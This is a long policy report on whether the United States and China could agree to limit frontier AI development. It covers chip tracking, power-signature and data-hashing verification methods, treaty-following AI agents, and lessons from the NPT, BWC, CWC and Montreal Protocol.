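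Companies also influence what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Firms that want fewer rules at home can argue that regulation would help a foreign rival. This makes the disagreement about risk harder to resolve, because the people who know the systems best also have a commercial interest in them.

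However, weak regulation is partly a choice. Chatham House says that the United States could regulate its AI industry, and that the most important companies are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. Those two governments therefore have legal power over most frontier AI development. They also have few firms to deal with, since Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make the crucial chips and a handful of cloud companies run them. Bessent's view is that the laboratories must answer for their own conduct, but his government could change that policy.

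AI development may not stay this concentrated. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects pursuing AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between two governments might then fail to prevent a race among everyone else, even if both complied fully.

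### Misuse by non-state actors

The four premises are weakest when the danger comes from terrorists and criminals. The Brookings Institution's *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. In the opening essay, Kyle Chan argues that both countries want to stop small groups from using AI to attack banks and power grids or to make biological weapons. Fearon likewise considers the spread of such weapons a greater danger from AGI than a war between great powers.

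Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, exchanges of information about people who have tried to misuse them, and emergency channels. Without common guidelines, an attacker refused by one country's models could turn to the other's. Hugging Face's defenders made the same switch, for good reasons. One country's precautions are therefore worth much more if the other takes them too, as in an assurance game. Emergency channels would help if, for example, a criminal group disguised an attack on an American bank as the work of the Chinese state.

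A government gives up no decisive lead by stopping its models from explaining how to make a pathogen, and it would gain little by secretly allowing it. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, sees this as the main attraction. He writes that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors without constraining either country's AI development. Qi Haotian adds that cooperation should deal with specific uses, advance in small steps and leave room for economic development. The new US-China incident channel resembles one of Chan's proposals.

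Michael O'Hanlon, an American military analyst, points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprint of nuclear facilities. He thinks efforts against misuse will probably succeed only if the major powers stop using the same technologies against each other. Zheng warns that an agreement between two countries will not be enough, because AI is cheap to use, easy to copy and already widespread, so attackers would move to whichever country had the weakest rules.

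Criminals are also hard to distinguish from states. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, according to Dodge and Hochberg. A government that uses AI for hacking will not want to tell its rival how it recognises hackers, and it may call a group criminal when the rival knows the group works for the state. Biological weapons are a more promising subject for agreement than cyberattacks because neither state has much use for a pathogen that would infect its own people. But an agreement limited to misuse would leave both countries free to race towards superintelligence.

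## Whether compliance could be checked

Two governments that agreed to stop racing would each want evidence that the other had stopped. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that inspectors could supply it, while Katzke and Futerman think imperfect evidence would be enough. Who is right depends on how much a government would gain by cheating and how soon the other would find out.

### How likely detection has to be

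Let T be a state's payoff from racing alone, R its payoff when both states hold back, and P its payoff when both race. Suppose a state cheats and its rival has a probability d of noticing before the cheat gains anything, in which case both go back to racing. The cheat's expected payoff is (1 − d)T + dP. A state gains nothing by cheating when this is at most R, which means d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P).

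In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, T was 7.5, R was 6 and P was 0. The required chance of detection is 1.5 divided by 7.5, or 20%, so inspectors could miss four violations out of five and still deter cheating. A bigger prize raises the requirement. If a lone winner gained 20 instead of 10, and the payoff from a joint race stayed the same, T would be 17.5 and the required chance would be about 66%. If the winner of a joint race also gained 20, the required chance would be 92%.

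Detection deters cheating less when it comes late. If a state that is caught cheating keeps enough of a lead to raise its payoff from 0 to 3, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 20% to 33%. If its payoff after being caught is above 6, even certain detection will not deter it. This is the problem of breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. For example, an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run a month after it ends may be too late.

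In an assurance game, a state gains less by defecting against a cooperating rival (T) than by cooperating with it (R), so a state that trusts its rival to cooperate needs no deterrent. It still needs grounds for that trust, which verification can provide.

### Why most proposals check chips

Inspectors could try to track any input to AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why most proposals focus on chips. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space. Chips are physical and expensive, and a company needs thousands of them for months to develop a frontier model.

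Few firms can make AI chips. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, in the worst case, halt production.

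Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did a developer do the work it declared? Did that work comply with the rules? Are known data centres doing anything undeclared? Are there any undeclared data centres? A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in known data centres but only 10% in hidden ones, a cheat would use a hidden one and face a 10% chance of being caught, which is too low even for the easiest case above.

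### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

Verification would begin with each government declaring its AI chips and data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, notes that the EU, the United States and China already require some reporting by AI developers, but that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Inspectors would therefore visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

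Scher and Thiergart think that compliance checks could start immediately if governments allowed access. Their November 2024 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

Public records already show who owns many AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, in a search limited to large sites.

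Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so chips would need better protection against tampering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends this technique for enforcing American export rules, partly because governments could learn from using it before they needed it for a treaty.

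Chips missing from the declarations are a harder problem. States can search for them by satellite without anyone's permission, mainly by looking for the cooling equipment of large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this works for sites using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. These findings apply to sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state trying to conceal a site could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than the public research suggests.

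How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap on training compute. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a strict cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach each level if its H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Cap on training compute (operations) | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
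|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A high cap is therefore much easier to verify than a low one. Inspectors would have months or years to find a site of either size if the cap were 10²⁷. A cap of 10²⁴ would prevent much more of the dangerous work, but a cheat could finish before anyone had analysed the satellite pictures.

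### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to learn what it is doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. A chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

Compliance could be checked by measuring the electricity that chips use, since different kinds of work produce different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A sensor outside the chip recorded its current for 23.4 hours while it trained a small model, ran a finished one or sat idle. Software learned the patterns of the permitted work (running the model and idling) and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 episodes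 in which training was hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This is impressive, but Kimpson also identifies a serious weakness: the software needs an honest recording of permitted work for comparison. If that recording is corrupt, the software can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson also did not test the software against an operator who keeps adjusting a disguise to beat it, as a determined state would.

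False alarms would also be a problem at scale. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands at once, but a test on one chip cannot show how well that would work.

Kimpson summarises two other tests from 2026, in which software was trained on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp's system identified training with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of chip. Against some unfamiliar disguises, detection fell to 48% and 43% respectively, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% with an additional test. Those low figures are above the 20% needed in the easiest case, but below the 66% needed when the prize is larger. A training run lasting months would give monitors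 many more chances to detect it, unless a disguise that worked once kept working.

Inspectors could instead monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes of all the traffic, short codes that change if the data change but don't reveal the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The operator would then have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check the data against the declared work.

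If a fraction p of the records are false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one. The device does not need a processor that both governments trust. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes. The design is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, not to detect the work itself, and it relies on physical monitoring to ensure that there are no other connections. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

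Another possibility is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users in text does. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for instance, letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. They consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code.

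Chips can also provide evidence. Some recent ones support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have used it in a pilot test of AI models. According to Lawfare, the approach could be applied at scale today. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Both may be right, because Anthropic volunteered for the pilot, whereas checks under a treaty would have to work even if a government was trying to cheat.

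### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Physical inspection needs the least new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring. It is not yet feasible to carry out the most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

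As a simple fallback, inspectors can have the chips switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, requires this wherever other checks cannot give enough assurance. It is far easier to confirm that a data centre is off than to work out what it is computing. But the owner would lose all the legitimate work the chips could have done, so with better monitoring, owners would lose much less under an agreement.

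People who work on a secret project can also reveal it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An engineer who told foreigners about a secret government project would risk prosecution for espionage in either country.

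Intelligence agencies can look for violations without permission by intercepting communications, recruiting sources and breaking into networks. However, a government that publishes its evidence may reveal its methods and lose the source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, other countries may not believe the accusation.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods into six layers, each of which, when complete, is meant to address all four of their questions on its own. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware and international relations, asking them to point out errors and answer technical questions. They also assessed more than 20 methods for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and setup time.

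| Layer | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Gives the clearest view of what chips do | States may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Can work with existing chips | Analysts probably need separate computers that both sides trust |
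| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Needs no permission | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Several mediocre layers of verification could together make a good system. If three layers each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 66%. In practice, a state that was good at evading one layer might be good at evading the others, so the real figure would be lower.

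Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they surveyed need years of research, but they think governments could verify many agreements even at short notice if inspectors had enough access. However, access is what governments are most reluctant to give.

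The 2026 studies made real progress on sensors and network devices, but they are still a long way from a working system in a rival's data centre, and few people are working on one. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya, who led the work on hashing, describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money, and says that mainland China has essentially no community working on treaty verification. One sign of change is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November 2026. It examines how the two countries could turn AI safety goals into claims that each can check.

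### When inspections reveal too much

Even a reliable method of checking compliance is useless if a government refuses to allow it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack.

In their model, state B can arm secretly and state A can offer it better terms in return for restraint. If B stays closed to inspectors, A has to rely on its own intelligence. A deal is then possible if

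δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the total value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. W is B's payoff from conflict once it has armed, V is its payoff with no deal, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ is the weight states give to the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For example, if δ is close to 1, λ is 10%, S is 10, W − V is 50 and k is 1, A must have at least a 33% chance of detecting such an attempt.

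If A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B can admit inspectors, which raises τ. But the inspectors may also learn where B is weak, which improves A's prospects in a war. If those prospects improve too much, A will do better by breaking the deal and attacking. In some cases, no level of inspection is both revealing enough for A and safe enough for B.

Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it, so the inspections never reassured the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that inspections were a sticking point in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev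 offered three a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains that the problem is worse when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, because inspectors then need to see more. It is also worse when the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors will then see more than they should. A technology with both problems falls into the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe mentioned in connection with AI.

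They tested the theory on 24 military technologies. States had failed to reach agreements on almost everything in the dead zone, including drones, cyber weapons and space weapons. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, but it is confined to relatively few places, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. AI's uses are also hard to tell apart, but they are far more widespread.

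### Checking a development limit

A cap on training compute partly avoids the problem of telling military from civilian uses, because it applies to both. Inspectors only need to check whether someone trained a model with more compute than the cap allows. But the cap also prevents useful civilian projects that need more.

Inspections could still reveal too much, because a large data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and possibly government work. The hashing device and confidential computing are meant to give inspectors a narrow answer, such as whether the records match the declared work, without exposing the secrets behind it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they would raise the chance of detection without much helping the inspecting side in a conflict. If such tools worked against a hostile state, they could take a compute cap out of the dead zone.

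Progress in algorithms will make any cap harder to verify. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a particular capability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. The 10,000 hidden chips in the earlier table could then train it in less than four days instead of 9.5 months. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent the same capability, and each lower cap would cover smaller and less visible sites. Faster chips and methods for training across distant sites make verification harder still.

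Baker and colleagues accept that compute limits probably cannot keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should instead cover the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or expensive experiments with algorithms, but that would be costly. A compute cap may therefore be most useful as a temporary measure.

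### Checking a deployment limit

To check a deployment limit, inspectors have to examine the models. If a treaty required developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, inspectors would need to know that they were testing the right model, that neither side could steal secrets or manipulate the test, and that the test measured the danger. Scher and Thiergart think that technology can help with the first two requirements, but that the science of testing AI is still at an early stage. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University adds that governments will keep disagreeing about where to draw red lines and where the test data should come from.

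Checks are most practical for a model that serves millions of people from large data centres, because inspectors could compare the model in use with the one that passed the test. Small deployments are much harder to check, because a state could run a frontier model for a hacking operation on a small number of chips hidden among a great deal of ordinary computing. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of chips for months, but acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous on a much smaller scale.

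Scher and Thiergart's most promising way to monitor every copy of a model is to keep its trained parameters in a secure data centre, which is impossible for open-weight models because their developers publish the parameters. Publishing a forbidden model would be one of the easiest violations to detect, because anyone could see it, but no penalty would get the copies back. A treaty that covered open-weight models would therefore need to require checks before publication.

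Limits on military use are the closest match to Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will behave safely. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on meaningful human involvement in military decisions, but a measurement could not easily confirm that either. To check it, a foreign inspector would probably need to see how the armed forces make decisions in combat, which few governments would allow.

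### AI agents that obey treaties

If inspectors cannot watch every use of an AI agent, developers could perhaps build it to refuse forbidden uses. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. A military agent could then refuse an order to attack a power grid that the treaty protected. States could make credible promises about their agents' behavior, with less need for foreign inspectors to monitor every instruction.

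The proposal depends on agents interpreting legal language reliably and not exploiting loopholes, and on states agreeing who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. None of this has yet been established. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably produce something similar for current AI systems, but that doing so might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones, because it resembles the general problem of making AI do what people intend.

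A rival would also have to confirm that a government was using the treaty-following version of its AI agents and had not kept another without the restriction. Treaty-following agents could reduce the number of actions that inspectors have to monitor, but inspectors would still have to check models and data centres.

### Testing the methods together

The United States and the Soviet Union once disagreed in a similar way about whether their tools were good enough. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because the United States doubted that it could verify the limit. American officials wanted to put a cable in the ground near each explosion and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements taken from a distance.

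In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Better relations between them also helped, but the experiment gave each side direct experience of the other's equipment before they had settled the final rules.

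The United States and China could do something similar with AI. Each could let the other install sensors at a small data centre running public models, try to hide training from the sensors, and compare the results. Neither would have to expose its best models or accept a cap first. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the ability to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A joint experiment would give that dialogue a practical task and could reveal weaknesses in the sensors before either government had to depend on them.

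## What earlier arms and environmental treaties show

Even if two governments could check each other's data centres, each would still need a reason to join an agreement and a way to deal with cheats. States have faced these problems with other dangerous technologies. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has done much better. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has many. The Montreal Protocol phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

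The table compares the five cases. For the treaties, the dates are the years in which they took effect.

| Case | What it limits | What members gain | How others check | What happens to violators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (proposed 1946) | All dangerous atomic work | Civilian atomic energy and, eventually, American disarmament | An international authority would have run the facilities | Punishment that no state could veto | The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949 |
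| NPT (1970, 191 parties) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Civilian nuclear technology and assurance about neighbours | IAEA inspections | UN sanctions, and sometimes attacks by other states | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
| BWC (1975, nearly 190 parties) | All biological weapons | Little beyond the ban itself | Voluntary reports | Complaints to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
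| CWC (1997, 193 parties) | All chemical weapons | Freer trade in chemicals and help after an attack | Inspections of stockpiles and industry | Loss of voting rights, and sanctions | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria kept using chemical weapons |
| Montreal Protocol (1989, 198 parties) | Chemicals that destroy ozone | Trade with other members, and money for poorer ones | Reported data and measurements of the air | Help first, then trade restrictions | Use of the chemicals fell by about 99% |

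### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told the other delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) describes the problem as preventing destructive uses and an arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy widely.

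Baruch started from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists had written a few months earlier. They proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous work, beginning with uranium mines, and leave safer uses to individual countries. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, they wanted to rely on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them.

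The two sides could not agree on who would make concessions first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. A June 2026 post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". Soviet diplomats wanted the bomb banned before any controls began. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

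A government that is behind in AI would have similar doubts about a limit that let the leader keep its advantage. Chinese officials might see a cap on new training as another plan to make them stop first, because even if both sides stopped on the same day, American companies would still have their finished models.

The history also casts doubt on whether a disaster would bring governments together. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, radical proposals can win official support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946, after the world had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the plan still failed. Governments may have to act on AI without such a clear warning.

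*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises one explanation, by Boudreaux and colleagues, of why the NPT did better. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what would make it stable and how they would gain from restraint.

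### Civilian technology in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a bargain between unequal members. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were keeping the same promise.

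IAEA inspectors check for diverted nuclear material mainly by measuring what a country has and comparing it with the records, so a government that diverts uranium has to explain why some is missing. They monitor more than 700 declared facilities, and the agency has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way.

Accounting for declared nuclear material cannot find material that a country has not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued a bomb, partly at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material, but countries can choose whether to accept it. North Korea refused the agency's demand for a special inspection in 1993. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb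 in 2006, and UN sanctions have not made it disarm.

Even so, the NPT's record is fairly good. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. Despite some cheating, the treaty probably helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. American security guarantees also helped, by giving countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own.

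The NPT is much weaker evidence that leading powers will restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union together added tens of thousands of warheads to their stockpiles after it took effect. The treaty would be an encouraging precedent if the United States and China wanted to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else. Agreeing to stop building it themselves would be harder, and the NPT's members have never achieved the equivalent for nuclear weapons.

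### A ban without inspectors

States that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban applies equally to every country, but its members never created an inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that they rely instead on each other's commitments and on information that governments volunteer.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and part of it looked like civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments did not learn how large the programme was until scientists began defecting in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

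Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss weapons work while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe see the same dilemma in AI.

The effect of the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to measure. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, which may discourage some from building them. But the convention gave other countries almost no protection against a powerful member that decided to cheat. A joint promise by Trump and Xi not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness if there were no way to check compliance.

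### Inspecting an industry

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under international supervision. They must also admit inspectors to ordinary chemical plants, because factories that make pesticides or plastics may handle ingredients for nerve gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has carried out thousands of inspections. Inspectors and companies agree on which areas and records are relevant, and companies can protect unrelated trade secrets.

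Chemical companies had a commercial reason to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the convention, so companies in those countries lose customers. The ban itself cost the industry little, since poison gas had hardly any civilian market.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and 97 production facilities. The United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023. This is the clearest measured success among the arms treaties, but it covers only what governments chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes. The treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights.

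The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council votes to stop it. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used this power, even against Syria. Governments may be reluctant to make such a serious accusation, or to invite one in return. AI negotiators could write a similar right into a treaty, but they should not assume anyone would use it.

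### Trade restrictions and payments

The Montreal Protocol began as a promise to halve the production of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Its members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside it. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer suppliers and customers, so they lost more by staying out. This helped turn the problem into something like an assurance game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do.

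Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and did not want to pay for more expensive refrigerators. Negotiators gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to pay the added cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. Members have cut their use of the controlled chemicals by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 condition in about 2066.

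When Russia and several of its neighbours missed the deadline for ending CFC production, other treaty members gave them money but limited the chemicals they could export. A more serious violation came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists could detect the emissions without China's permission because the gas spread through the atmosphere, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

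*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites some evidence that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. It describes trade and the sharing of benefits as the most promising incentives for an AI agreement.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

The most important difference between frontier AI and what earlier treaties restricted is commercial value. The companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes to the same customers. Under a limit on frontier AI, companies would have to give up the product they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop, and nobody has a substitute that does the same work. The nuclear bargain is hard to copy for the same reason. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, but the general abilities that make an AI model more useful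 may also make it more dangerous. Negotiators could exempt specialised systems, such as those used in medicine, but these would meet only part of the demand for AI.

AI also changes faster than most treaties. NPT members review the treaty every five years but have never amended it. CWC members first changed their list of controlled chemicals in 2019, a year after Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Britain. The Montreal Protocol is a better model because its members can tighten existing controls by a vote that binds everyone, without another round of ratification. Within five years of signing, they had replaced their plan to halve CFC production with one to end it in rich countries by 1996. Even this process might be too slow for AI if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

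Private ownership is a less serious obstacle than it may seem, because governments already have legal tools for regulating companies. Nuclear weapons belong to governments, whereas private industry has a much stronger role in AI safety (McNamara 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*). But the chemical plants and CFC factories were mostly private too, and the US Congress passed laws that made American companies comply with both treaties. The American nuclear regulator also keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. McNamara worries, though, that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments were.

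The closest treaty precedent for AI therefore depends partly on how much compute a dangerous model needs. As long as developers need thousands of chips, inspectors can look for large stocks of scarce hardware, as they do for nuclear material. If a small team could do the same work on ordinary computers, governments would be closer to the position of BWC members, who cannot tell from outside what a laboratory is doing.

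### An atomic agency for AI

Proposals for an AI counterpart to the IAEA depend on dangerous AI remaining in the first of these positions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI, because both tie legal promises to technical inspection.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes three measures. Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before a large training run. An International AI Agency would then help develop common safeguards, monitor whether countries applied them and promote access to the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied could import the most advanced AI chips.

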